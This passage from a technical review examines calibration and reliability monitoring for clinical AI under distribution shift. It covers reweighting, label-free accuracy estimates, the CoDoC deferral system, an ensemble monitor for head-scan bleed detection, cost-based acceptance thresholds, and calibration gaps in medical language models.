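External calibrators usually see the answer, which gives them an advantage over Yax and colleagues' models, which had to predict before there was an answer to check. Xiao and colleagues' calibrator could compare an answer with its own knowledge, which would explain why its ranking transferred to TriviaQA. A calibrator that sees only the question, or that judges answers in a field it has no knowledge of, is closer to the position of Yax and colleagues' models. Their experiment also used small models that answered without reasoning.

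### When the primary model improves

A calibrator that depends on its own knowledge can become out of date as the primary model keeps learning. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, simulated updates with versions of three open models saved at successive stages of training. They point out that most questions don't test whether a confidence score is current, because easy questions stay easy and an old score is usually still about right.

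They therefore collected the questions that one version answered correctly and another got wrong. A score that tracks the model's knowledge should be higher for the version that is right. The middle column of the table below shows how often this happened on trivia questions. Ties count as half, and gains and losses of knowledge are weighted equally. The ranges cover the three models.

| Source of the confidence score | Right version scored higher | AUROC on all questions |
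|---|---|---|
| Scores copied from an older version | 50% | 0.83 to 0.85 |
| Calibrator trained on older versions | 61% to 67% | 0.83 to 0.88 |
| Probability of the new version's own answer | 63% to 68% | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Calibrator trained on the new versions | 67% to 69% | 0.89 to 0.90 |

The copied scores contain no information about the new version, yet their AUROC on all questions was above 0.8. A clinic that retested its calibrator after an update could see a similar figure and conclude that nothing was wrong. It would learn more from the questions that only one of the two versions answered correctly. To find them, the clinic has to run a set of labelled questions through the old version and store the answers before the update, then run the same set through the new version.

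The trained calibrators in this table were fine-tuned copies of the primary model, which an outsider can't build. For an external comparison, Wang and colleagues used Xiao and colleagues' general calibrator, whose base model has 8 billion parameters. On the changed questions, it did about as well as the calibrators trained on the new versions when the primary model was the smallest one. It did clearly worse on the two stronger models, which could answer more questions that the calibrator's base model couldn't.

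This limits the earlier finding that a calibrator can transfer to new models without adjustment, because the transfer works only while the calibrator has the knowledge needed to judge the answers. If a clinic keeps the same calibrator through several model updates, the calibrator will probably get worse at recognising newly learned facts, even if its AUROC on the clinic's old test questions barely changes.

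### Training on some shifted cases

An early remedy was to train the calibrator on some unfamiliar cases. Kamath and colleagues took a model trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages and tested it on an even mixture of familiar questions and questions from another dataset, such as one built from news articles or web search results. The model's own probabilities were too high on the unfamiliar questions compared with the familiar ones, so any single threshold accepted too many wrong answers on the unfamiliar ones.

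The calibrator was a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. Its inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. One version was trained on 3,200 familiar questions, and another on 1,600 familiar questions and 1,600 from a third dataset that was not in the test. The table gives the share of questions that the system could answer while keeping a fixed accuracy, averaged over 20 pairings of datasets.

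| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator, familiar questions only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, familiar and shifted questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Of the 7.8 points gained at 80% accuracy, 5.4 came from training a calibrator at all and 2.4 from adding the shifted questions to its training data. The 2.4-point gain is small, but those questions were unlike the test data, so a developer doesn't have to foresee the exact change. Using them to retrain the primary model instead gave 51.8%, less than either calibrator. A clinic could similarly include cases from several hospitals in the calibrator's training data, even if none of them is its own.

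Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, improved results further by adding a numerical summary of the question and passage from the primary model's final layer. They trained a calibrator on two datasets and tested it on four others. Coverage at 80% accuracy rose from 51.5% with Kamath and colleagues' inputs to 57.6% with the summaries of the original text and a paraphrased passage. Summaries from a general-purpose language model, which an outsider can compute, worked almost as well. Mbacke and colleagues, by contrast, saw no reliable gain from question embeddings.

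### Reweighting the old labels

If only the mix of cases has changed, a clinic can reuse its old labels by counting the cases that have become more common more heavily. For any loss $\ell$ that depends on the case and its true answer,

$$E_{\text{new}}[\ell] = E_{\text{old}}[w(x)\,\ell], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

The weight $w(x)$ is called the density ratio. To estimate it, a developer mixes equal numbers of old and new cases and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a case a probability $d$ of being new, the case's weight is $d/(1-d)$. The new cases don't need labels.

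In the example of the two scanners, the first machine's share fell from 500 of 700 answers to 200, so each of its old answers gets a weight of 0.4. The second machine's answers get a weight of 2.5. The reweighted accuracy is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 490 + 2.5 \times 175}{0.4 \times 500 + 2.5 \times 200} = \frac{633.5}{700} = 0.905,$$

which is the true accuracy after the change. The price is precision. With such uneven weights, the 700 labels are worth only about 368 equally weighted ones.

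The method requires every kind of new case to appear among the old ones, because no weight can make up for a scanner with no labelled scans. It also requires the model's accuracy on each kind of case to be the same as before. A clinic can check the first requirement by looking at the inputs, but it needs new labels to check the second.

She et al. used a similar ratio in their unsuccessful correction, but they adjusted individual confidence scores rather than refitting a calibrator, so their result doesn't show that reweighted training fails. A refitted calibrator would still need at least one input that separates right answers from wrong ones on the new questions.

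When prevalence has changed instead, the developer weights by disease and not by appearance. Going from 30% to 5% prevalence, each old case with the disease gets a weight of 0.05/0.30 = 0.17 and each case without it a weight of 0.95/0.70 = 1.36. If the clinic doesn't know the new prevalence, it can estimate it from the share $m$ of results that are positive:

$$\pi' = \frac{m - (1 - \text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

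With 14% positive results, this gives (0.14 − 0.10)/0.80 = 5%.

The two methods can reach very different conclusions from the same data. Suppose a clinic sees the share of positive test results fall from 34% to 14% and has no other information. If it assumes covariate shift, so that a given result is as likely to be right as before, it would conclude that 79% of the positive results are right and about 15% of its patients have the disease. If it assumes instead that sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, it would conclude that 32% of the positive results are right and 5% of its patients have the disease. Both assumptions fit the unlabelled data perfectly, but the two percentages of correct positives are so far apart that labels for even a few dozen positive results would show which assumption to use.

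### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods try to estimate how reliable the outputs are in the new setting without labelling any of them. Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*, propose one called SUDO, short for pseudo-label discrepancy. It works on groups of cases with similar scores:

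1. Run the model on the new, unlabelled cases and sort them into groups by score, such as 0.8 to 0.9.
2. Take a sample from one group and provisionally call every case in it diseased.
3. Train a small classifier to tell these cases from old cases known to be healthy.
4. Test that classifier on other old cases whose labels are known.
5. Repeat the process with the sample called healthy and old cases known to be diseased, and compare the two classifiers.

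If nearly all the cases in the group have the disease, the first classifier learns a real difference and does well on the labelled cases, while the second learns from mislabelled examples and does badly. If the group is half diseased and half healthy, the two perform about equally. A large gap in performance therefore suggests that the model's scores in that range reliably identify one class.

Kiyasseh and colleagues tested SUDO on two skin-cancer models that had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.92 on their original data. On 656 images from patients with more varied skin tones, the AUROCs fell to 0.56 and 0.67. Across ten score ranges, the absolute correlation between SUDO and the true share of cancers was 0.84 for the first model and 0.76 for the second. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, it was 0.79. SUDO also ranked the two skin-cancer models correctly. Each correlation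 is based on only ten points. The correlations show that SUDO can rank groups by their make-up, but they don't show that it can estimate the error rate in any group.

The method assumes that new patients with the disease resemble old patients with the disease more than they resemble old healthy ones. In simulations, it still worked when the classes were severely imbalanced and when there was a third class that the model had never seen. It became much less informative when the researchers drastically changed how the classes were distributed relative to each other. It also needs accurate labels on the old cases. When the researchers randomly flipped half of those labels, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.33. The method scores groups, so it cannot give a score for a single patient.

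Garg and colleagues proposed a simpler method in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). The developer sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases scoring above it equals the model's known accuracy on those cases. The share of new cases scoring above the same threshold is the estimate of the model's accuracy on the new cases. For example, suppose the model got 900 of 1,000 old cases right, and 900 scored above 0.6. If only 750 of 1,000 new cases score above 0.6, the estimate is 75%. The method assumes that confidence falls in step with accuracy, so the estimate will be too high if the model makes new errors with the same confidence as before.

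An estimate of overall accuracy can also be nearly right but of little help to a clinic deciding which results to defer. In the prevalence example, the calibrator fitted at 30% prevalence would give scores averaging 93% at 5% prevalence. This is close to the true accuracy of 90%, even though about two thirds of the positive results would be wrong.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data under every possible shift. Suppose a new guideline changes a diagnostic threshold, so that some patients who counted as healthy now count as diseased. The scans, the model's answers and the calibrator's scores stay the same, so any method that uses only those will return the same estimate even though the true accuracy has changed. It is therefore safer to use methods such as SUDO to decide which groups of cases clinicians should label first than to estimate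 accuracy.

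## Two clinical systems built around a locked diagnostic model

Regulators clear one fixed, or "locked", version of a diagnostic model, so hospitals usually have to use it as the vendor supplies it. Two teams have built systems for deciding when to rely on a locked model. CoDoC, which Google published in 2023, uses past records to find the scores at which clinicians do better than the model. The Ensembled Monitoring Model, which a Stanford team published in 2025, compares each of the model's outputs with the outputs of five other networks.

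### How CoDoC chooses which cases to defer

CoDoC stands for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, fitted it to three pieces of information about each past case:

- the score between 0 and 1 that the diagnostic model gave;
- the clinician's opinion, which the clinician formed without the model;
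- the confirmed diagnosis, for example from a biopsy.

CoDoC needs only the model's score for a new patient and doesn't use the images. An ordinary calibrator estimates how often the model is right at that score. CoDoC also accounts for how often clinicians are right on cases with that score, because deferring a hard case doesn't help if the clinician is more likely than the model to get it wrong.

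Let $c$ be the model's score and $\theta$ the threshold at which the model reports disease. Let $y$ be 1 if the patient has the disease, and $h$ be 1 if the clinician reported it. CoDoC aims for the highest value of $\lambda \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{specificity}$, where the hospital chooses the weight $\lambda$. The advantage of deferring at score $c$ is then

$$A(c) = \begin{cases} \lambda f(c, h{=}1 \mid y{=}1) - (1-\lambda) f(c, h{=}1 \mid y{=}0) & \text{if } c < \theta \\ (1-\lambda) f(c, h{=}0 \mid y{=}0) - \lambda f(c, h{=}0 \mid y{=}1) & \text{if } c \ge \theta. \end{cases}$$

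Here $f(c, h \mid y)$ is the joint density of the score $c$ and the clinician's opinion $h$ among patients with disease status $y$. CoDoC defers at every score where $A(c)$ is positive, and these scores form the deferral region.

Suppose a screening programme has records for 200 women with cancer and 10,000 without, and the model reports cancer at scores of 0.5 or more. The last two columns show how deferring every case in a band would change the programme's results, in percentage points.

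| Score | Cancers (found by clinician) | Healthy women (cleared by clinician) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 4 (1) | 8,000 (7,760) | +0.5 | −2.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 26 (16) | 1,500 (1,400) | +8.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 40 (36) | 450 (380) | −2.0 | +3.8 |
| Above 0.8 | 130 (105) | 50 (30) | −12.5 | +0.3 |

If CoDoC defers a case scored below 0.5, the clinician may find a cancer that the model missed or recall a healthy woman. If it defers a case scored above 0.5, the clinician may spare a healthy woman a recall or miss a cancer that the model found. With $\lambda = 0.5$, CoDoC would defer the two middle bands, about a fifth of all cases. The combined sensitivity would be 91% and the specificity 97.8%, compared with 85% and 95% for the model alone and 79% and 95.7% for the clinician alone. If the hospital cared more about missed cancers and set $\lambda$ above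 about 0.66, CoDoC would keep the model's positive reports for scores between 0.5 and 0.8.

### Why plain threshold search is unstable

An earlier method, threshold search, finds the two cut-offs that would have given the best combined results on past cases. Moving a cut-off past a case on which the clinician and the model agree doesn't change the results, so many pairs of cut-offs can tie. When there are few cancers, one or two can also determine the best cut-offs. In one US dataset, Dvijotham and colleagues had only 26 cancers for fitting, so each accounted for 3.8 percentage points of sensitivity.

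CoDoC smooths the records first. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at each recorded score and adds the bumps together:

$$\hat f(c) = \frac{1}{nb} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{c - c_i}{b}\right).$$

$K$ is the shape of the bump, $b$ is its width and $n$ is the number of records. The smoothed advantage function crosses zero at definite points, which settles the ties. If $b$ is too small, the curve fits individual patients, and if it is too large, it smooths away real differences between neighbouring scores. The researchers therefore tried several amounts of smoothing and chose among them using separate labelled cases. On the large datasets, smoothing and threshold search gave almost identical results. On the small US dataset, smoothing did better on new cases.

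*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), a summary of the published paper, puts the training data needed at a few hundred examples. In the main UK experiment, however, the researchers fitted the deferral model to 12,169 cases, including 243 cancers, and used another 48,586 cases, including 955 cancers, to choose the smoothing. The developers had also used these cases to tune the diagnostic model's settings, so the model may have looked slightly more reliable on them than on new patients. They kept the test cases separate from both steps.

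### Results in breast screening

The UK test set covered 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In British screening, two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The researchers simulated CoDoC accepting some of the model's reports and passing the other cases to the readers, whose opinions were already on record.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads per case |
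|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| One reader | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

The single reader had lower sensitivity and specificity than the model, but deferring 15% of cases to that reader raised specificity from 93.9% to 96.5% with almost no loss of sensitivity. A clinician who is less accurate overall can still improve the results by being more accurate than the model on the cases that CoDoC defers.

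The published headline result is 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with no additional missed cancers and about two thirds less reading (66% in the preprint). The preprint's sensitivity and specificity imply a smaller drop in false positives, about 21%, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%.

Dvijotham and colleagues also describe CoDoC with one reader as more accurate than double reading. That claim is weaker, because the version that needed only 0.15 reads per case had a sensitivity of 64.4%, against 67.6% for double reading, so it would have missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. Another setting, which deferred to double reading, raised sensitivity to 71.0% but lowered specificity to 95.1%. It would have found about 14 more cancers than double reading and recalled about 250 more healthy women. The researchers counted its specificity as no worse than that of double reading because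 their test allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points.

### Other sites and other readers

CoDoC also improved on single readers in two US datasets. In one, where the diagnostic model came from a different developer, CoDoC raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and cut reading by 53%, while sensitivity stayed at 96.7%. That is 29 of about 30 cancers, which is too few to detect a modest loss of sensitivity.

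The other dataset came from a screening centre where the diagnostic model from the UK experiment performed noticeably worse than it had in the UK. CoDoC found 56.9% of the 174 cancers there, compared with 50.0% for the readers and 48.3% for the model. Its gain over the readers had a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 13.2 percentage points.

At both US sites, the researchers fitted a new deferral model to local cases. The results therefore show that a hospital can adapt CoDoC with its own labels, but not that it could use another hospital's deferral region. According to the preprint, 40 cases from the new centre were enough. At that centre's cancer rate, a random sample of 40 would contain less than one cancer on average, so the researchers presumably selected the cases to include more cancers.

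Two analyses of the UK data kept the deferral region fixed. CoDoC improved the sensitivity or specificity of every reader whose opinions were not in the fitting data, by an average of 5.4 and 0.9 percentage points respectively. It also deferred more women over 70, a group in which the model gave many more false positives than the readers, although it had no information about age. Using the scores alone, CoDoC recovered much of the lost specificity in that group but still did not match the readers.

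### Tuberculosis and the limits of the score

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays to decide who should have a laboratory test for tuberculosis. The data came from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, half for fitting and half for testing. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

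| System | Alone | With CoDoC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% / 65.6% | 90.5% / 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% / 62.5% | 89.3% / 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% / 67.9% | 90.6% / 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

For systems 1 to 3, CoDoC cut false positives by 5% to 15% without a significant loss of sensitivity, but it required a radiologist's read for one in every three or four patients. For systems 4 and 5, specificity rose but sensitivity fell by a percentage point or more. A system can trade sensitivity for specificity without a radiologist by raising its own threshold.

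To find out whether a better deferral rule could have helped systems 4 and 5, the researchers allowed up to ten separate deferral regions and fitted them directly to the test cases, which gives an unrealistically good result. Even then, the combined performance was barely better than the systems' own. At almost every score, the radiologists had no useful advantage. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays for a deferral system.

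The check covers only rules based on the system's score. CoDoC treats two patients with the same score identically, even if a radiologist would easily diagnose one and miss the other. A rule that also used the image or another model's output might still have found useful cases to defer.

### From simulation to practice

CoDoC's results all come from historical records, and no prospective test seems to have followed. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), published in November, still cites only the original breast cancer and tuberculosis evaluations. The notice with the public code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Repository for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians (CoDoC)*, forbids clinical use.

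The closest real-world evidence comes from German breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a commercial system with two fixed thresholds. The system tags low-scoring examinations as normal. If a radiologist clears an examination with a very high score, it shows a warning that prompts a second look. Among 461,818 women, the adjusted cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with the system and 5.7 without it, and recall rates were similar. Radiologists chose when to use the system, so the comparison depends on the adjustment.

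Radiologists still read every examination in the German study, whereas CoDoC would leave many unread. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving the examinations tagged as normal unread would have reduced reading by 56.7%, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the system. The programme would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group. Cancers that both the system and the radiologists missed will appear only in later follow-up. In GEMINI, a more recent British study described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people also continued to read every mammogram.

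CoDoC's simulations also assume that clinicians would handle deferred cases as they did in the past. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. On decisions where the AI was likely to be wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time without its predictions and 50% with them. Replacing those predictions with the message "the model defers to you" recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left significantly more conditions untreated than they did without AI.

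If a similar effect occurred in breast screening, clinicians would find fewer cancers among deferred cases than expected from their old records. The effect may be weaker there, because a mammogram reader would see no AI prediction at all, while the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment could still see the AI's predictions about the patient's other conditions.

### Five networks check each head scan

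CoDoC needs a graded score, which some commercial products don't provide. The detector that Fang and colleagues monitored reports only whether a head scan shows bleeding and which slices look suspicious. Their Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) gets a graded signal from outside the product. It consists of five networks with different designs, each trained separately to detect bleeding. The training data were 18,370 public scans, 41% of which showed bleeding.

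Each of the five networks outputs yes or no for the new scan, so the share that agrees with the detector can be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. The researchers measured the detector's accuracy at each level of agreement and, with advice from radiologists, sorted the levels into three groups.

| Detector's report | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
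| Bleed | 100% | 60% or 80% | 0% to 40% |
| No bleed | 100% | 20% to 80% | 0% |

This is a simple form of recalibration that uses agreement as the score and a separate map for each kind of report. The researchers appear to have set the groups on the same scans they used for evaluation, which would make the results slightly optimistic.

### When the monitor and the detector make the same error

The evaluation covered 2,919 scans from Stanford, 1,315 of them with bleeding. The numbers in brackets give the scans on which the detector reported a bleed, then those on which it reported none.

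| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 (632, 847) | 138 (21, 117) |
| At least one network disagreed | 848 (151, 697) | 454 (39, 415) |

(Fang and colleagues label the bracketed numbers only as positive and negative. They add up to 1,315 scans with bleeding only if they refer to the detector's reports.)

The detector was right on 91% of scans with full agreement and 65% of the others. Of its 592 errors, 532 were missed bleeds, so its sensitivity was only about 60%, while its specificity was 96%. If a hospital considered only whether agreement was full, the AUROC for separating right reports from wrong ones would be 0.70. Using the individual agreement levels could raise that figure.

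All five networks agreed with the detector on 138 of its errors, and the monitor places all 138 in its increased-confidence group. These cases make up 23% of the detector's errors and about 5% of all scans, which Fang and colleagues describe as a small percentage. In 117 of them, the detector and all five networks missed a bleed.

Independent networks would rarely fail together like this. If each network missed 20% of bleeds independently, all five would miss about one bleed in 3,000. All five networks missed the same 22% of the 532 bleeds that the detector missed. Independent errors would produce that figure only if each network missed 74% of those bleeds.

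Much of the overlap comes from the images themselves. Most of the shared errors involved very small bleeds or features that look like bleeding, such as calcification. In a separate analysis of 281 annotated scans, the volume of blood was by far the strongest predictor of full agreement when a bleed was present. Training each network separately doesn't make a faint bleed easier to detect. Shared training data may also add to the overlap, but the vendor doesn't disclose whether it used the same public scans. Fang and colleagues suggest training the networks on artificial examples of difficult scans, but they did not test this.

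The detector's "no bleed" reports are still wrong less often when there is full agreement. At 30% prevalence, the evaluation counts imply that 15% of all "no bleed" reports would be wrong, compared with 7% of those with full agreement. At 5% prevalence, the figures would be 2.2% and 0.9%.

### Benefits and false alarms

Fang and colleagues estimated the effect of having radiologists recheck every scan in the decreased-confidence group, assuming the radiologists always reached the right answer. They counted a recheck as a false alarm if the detector had been right. They reported the benefit as the relative rise in accuracy for each kind of detector report, but false alarms as a share of all scans, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. The fourth column below converts the benefit to errors corrected per 1,000 scans, using the detector's sensitivity and specificity.

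| Report | Prevalence | Relative gain in accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 scans | False alarms per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 30% | 4.7% | 8 | 8.9 |
| Bleed | 15% | 11% | 10 | 4.5 |
| Bleed | 5% | 38% | 11 | 1.4 |
| No bleed | 30% | 3.4% | 23 | 11 |
| No bleed | 15% | 1.4% | 11 | 13 |
| No bleed | 5% | 0.41% | 4 | 14 |

For reports of a bleed, the monitor becomes more useful as prevalence falls, because more of those reports are wrong. The researchers concluded that the monitor was worthwhile for these reports at every prevalence, but for "no bleed" reports only at 30% prevalence.

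The converted figures are more favourable for the "no bleed" reports. At 15% prevalence, about 24 rechecks would find 11 missed bleeds, and at 5%, about 18 would find four. Many hospitals would accept that amount of work to find a bleed. The larger weakness is that the monitor flags too few of the missed bleeds. At any prevalence, it puts about 19% of them in the decreased-confidence group. Another 22% have full agreement, and the rest are in the middle group, where the radiologist gets no particular warning.

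The assumption that radiologists always correct a flagged error is also optimistic, because scans that the networks disagree on tend to be hard for people too.

### How much data the five networks need

The monitor needs no labels once it is running, but a hospital needs labelled scans to train the networks and to measure the detector's accuracy at each level of agreement. In the preprint, the benefit of more training data levelled off at about 10,000 scans. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), published after the journal version, puts that point at 4,592 scans, roughly a quarter of the full dataset. Carey, in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, also reports near-optimal performance with that number. Adding networks improved performance, but there was little further gain beyond four or five.

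More training data did not always help. At 5% prevalence, small networks trained on only 918 scans were among the best at identifying the detector's errors. The researchers suspect that large networks trained on all the data adapted too closely to the training set's 41% prevalence. The 2026 brief also reports that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race, so a hospital should measure the detector's accuracy at each agreement level for each of its main patient groups.

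### What each system can miss

CoDoC learns from outcomes and from clinicians' past decisions, while EMM relies on other networks' opinions of the same scan.

| | CoDoC | EMM |
|---|---|---|
| Needed from the diagnostic model | A graded score | A yes or no |
| Labelled data | Scores, clinicians' opinions and diagnoses | Scans and diagnoses |
| Information about a new patient | The score | The score-free report and the scan |
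| Errors it tends to miss | Errors at scores where the model is usually better than clinicians | Errors that the other networks share |
| Knowledge of clinicians' accuracy | Yes | No |

If the diagnostic model scores a cancer at 0.05, CoDoC would accept the "no cancer" report, because the model usually does better than clinicians at such low scores. A monitor like EMM runs other networks on the same image, so it could flag the case if they detect the tumour. If all the networks miss a type of faint bleed that radiologists usually find, EMM would assign increased confidence to the detector's report. CoDoC could learn to defer such cases if the detector gave them distinctive scores, because radiologists would do better at those scores in its records.

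The two systems also require different work from the hospital after a vendor's update. An update that changes the scores makes CoDoC's records obsolete, so the hospital must run old cases through the new version or wait for new diagnoses. The UK study followed women for 39 months to establish their diagnoses. EMM's networks would still work after an update, but the hospital would have to remeasure the detector's accuracy at each agreement level.

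A hospital with the right records could combine the two approaches by using EMM's agreement level in place of the score in CoDoC's advantage function. With only six levels for each kind of report, simple counts could replace the smoothed densities. The hospital would then learn whether its radiologists do better than the detector when the networks disagree, as Fang and colleagues assumed. It would also learn how many bleeds its radiologists would find among those that all the networks miss.

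## Acting on a reliability score in the clinic

A clinic that has a reliability score for each output must still decide how high the score should be to act on the output without review. CoDoC sets its cut-offs from clinicians' past results, and the Ensembled Monitoring Model uses levels of agreement between networks. If the score is calibrated, the clinic can work out the threshold by weighing the harm from an unreviewed error against the effort of a review.

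### The acceptance rule

Let $L$ be the cost of acting on a wrong output and $C$ the cost of a clinician's review. If an output is right with probability $p$, accepting it costs $(1-p)L$ on average. Reviewing it costs $C$, assuming for now that the reviewer always finds the right answer. Accepting is cheaper when

$$(1-p)L < C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 1 - \frac{C}{L}.$$

With $L = 100$ and $C = 2$, the threshold is 0.98. The threshold depends only on the ratio of $L$ to $C$, so the clinic has to judge how many reviews it would carry out to prevent one error, which is 50 in this example. It doesn't need to put a price on the error.

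The rule treats the score as a probability, so the score must be accurate as well as rank outputs correctly. Suppose that after a distribution shift, outputs scored 0.98 are right only 90% of the time. Each one the clinic accepts now costs 10 on average instead of 2, although the scores look the same as before. Scores that are too low do less damage, because an unnecessary review wastes at most 2. The clinic would waste that much on each output scored 0.97 if those outputs were always right.

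Reviewers also make mistakes. If a share $e$ of cases is still wrong after review, the expected loss from a review is $C + eL$ and the threshold falls to $1 - e - C/L$. For $e = 0.03$, the threshold is 0.95. The clinic should measure $e$ on the cases it actually defers, because these tend to be harder than average.

### Missed disease and false alarms

A wrong "no bleed" report can lead to a patient's death, while a wrong "bleed" report usually leads to an unnecessary second look or test. If the clinic assigns a loss of 1,000 to the first error, 20 to the second and still 2 to a review, it should accept "no bleed" reports only when their reliability score is above 0.998, but can accept "bleed" reports above 0.90.

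A single threshold of 0.98 would be wrong for both "bleed" and "no bleed" reports. It would accept a "no bleed" report scored 0.985, with an average loss of 15, when a review has a loss of 2. It would also send a "bleed" report scored 0.95 for review, although accepting it would have an average loss of only 1.

Many deferral systems use a single threshold. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a language model that reads medical reports and defers the cases whose predicted probability of disease is closest to 0.5. This rule treats a missed disorder and a false alarm as equally serious.

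Strong and colleagues also point out that the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), can hide poor calibration in the rarer kind of report. Suppose a model gives 950 patients a 2% probability of disease, and 19 of them have it. It gives another 50 patients a 95% probability, but only 35 of them have it. The probabilities for the second group are 25 percentage points too high, yet the ECE is only 0.0125 because the group is so small. Strong and colleagues propose giving sparsely filled bins more weight, but with their settings the error in this example rises only to about 0.016. It is therefore clearer to report calibration separately for positive and negative results.

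### Scores that are wrong for some patients

A reliability threshold of 0.98 protects a patient only if the score is accurate for similar patients. A score can be calibrated on average and still be too high in one specialty and too low in another.

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025) tested 12 language models on 1,965 questions from five specialties. The models' stated confidence averaged 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. GPT-4o, one of the most accurate, was right on 84.4% of psychiatry questions and 70.9% of internal medicine questions. If its stated confidence is similar in both fields, a single recalibration map would give both fields an average score of about 74%, ten points too low for psychiatry and three too high for internal medicine. Omar calls for a separate calibration curve for each model in each specialty.

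Small samples make differences in reliability between specialties hard to confirm. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto had language models produce sets of possible answers that were meant to include the right one 90% of the time. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B's sets included the right answer for 90.1% of questions overall but only 86.2% in infectious diseases. The lower figure may not reflect a real weakness in that specialty, because with 145 questions per specialty, chance alone would produce about as much variation as the researchers saw across the six specialties.

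The group of cases where the score is unreliable may also be narrower than a specialty. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) examined a model that was slightly underconfident overall. When moderate Alzheimer-type symptoms competed with signs of depression, the model's confidence averaged 72.8%, but it was right in only four of nine trials. Nine trials are too few to establish an error rate, but the gap is a reason to collect more labels for cases like these.

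Details that should not affect the answer can also change a model's reliability. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) added one sentence about the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both to 2,364 medical exam questions. They measured confidence by the agreement among ten sampled answers. The table shows the change in percentage points after a sentence about sexual orientation, for four of their nine models.

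| Model | Accuracy, "heterosexual" | Accuracy, "homosexual" | Confidence, "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −1.4 | −3.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.7 | −2.9 | −2.6 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | −2.7 | −7.2 | −5.5 |

The researchers conclude that the added sentence damaged calibration, mainly because Brier scores rose (by 29% for Llama-3.1-70B). However, the Brier score also tends to rise when a model makes more errors. For three of these models, confidence fell nearly as much as accuracy, so the average gap between them changed by less than two points. The clearest loss of calibration is in GPT-4.1-mini, whose confidence exceeded its accuracy by 13 points without the added sentence and 16 points with it.

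Individual cases can be worse than these averages. When GPT-5.1 answered without a list of options, the sentence led it to change a correct diagnosis of kidney failure caused by liver disease to HIV-related kidney disease, and its confidence stayed high. A clinic can test for this by running each test case with and without the detail. It can see which answers change without labels, but it needs labels to tell which version is right. Deleting such details from records is not a safe remedy, because they sometimes matter clinically and a model may infer them anyway.

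Patients with incomplete records are another group at risk. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 confidence methods on three medical datasets, giving the model between 1% and 100% of each patient's information. Some methods based on stated confidence did best on two datasets of consultations but clearly worse on exam cases. The researchers argue that a diagnosis can fit everything known about a patient and still be unreliable because too little is known. Their own method therefore looks up the typical symptoms of the proposed disease and checks which ones the record supports, contradicts or leaves out. A calibrator validated on complete exam cases could give scores that are too high at the start of a consultation.

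### How people respond to reliability information

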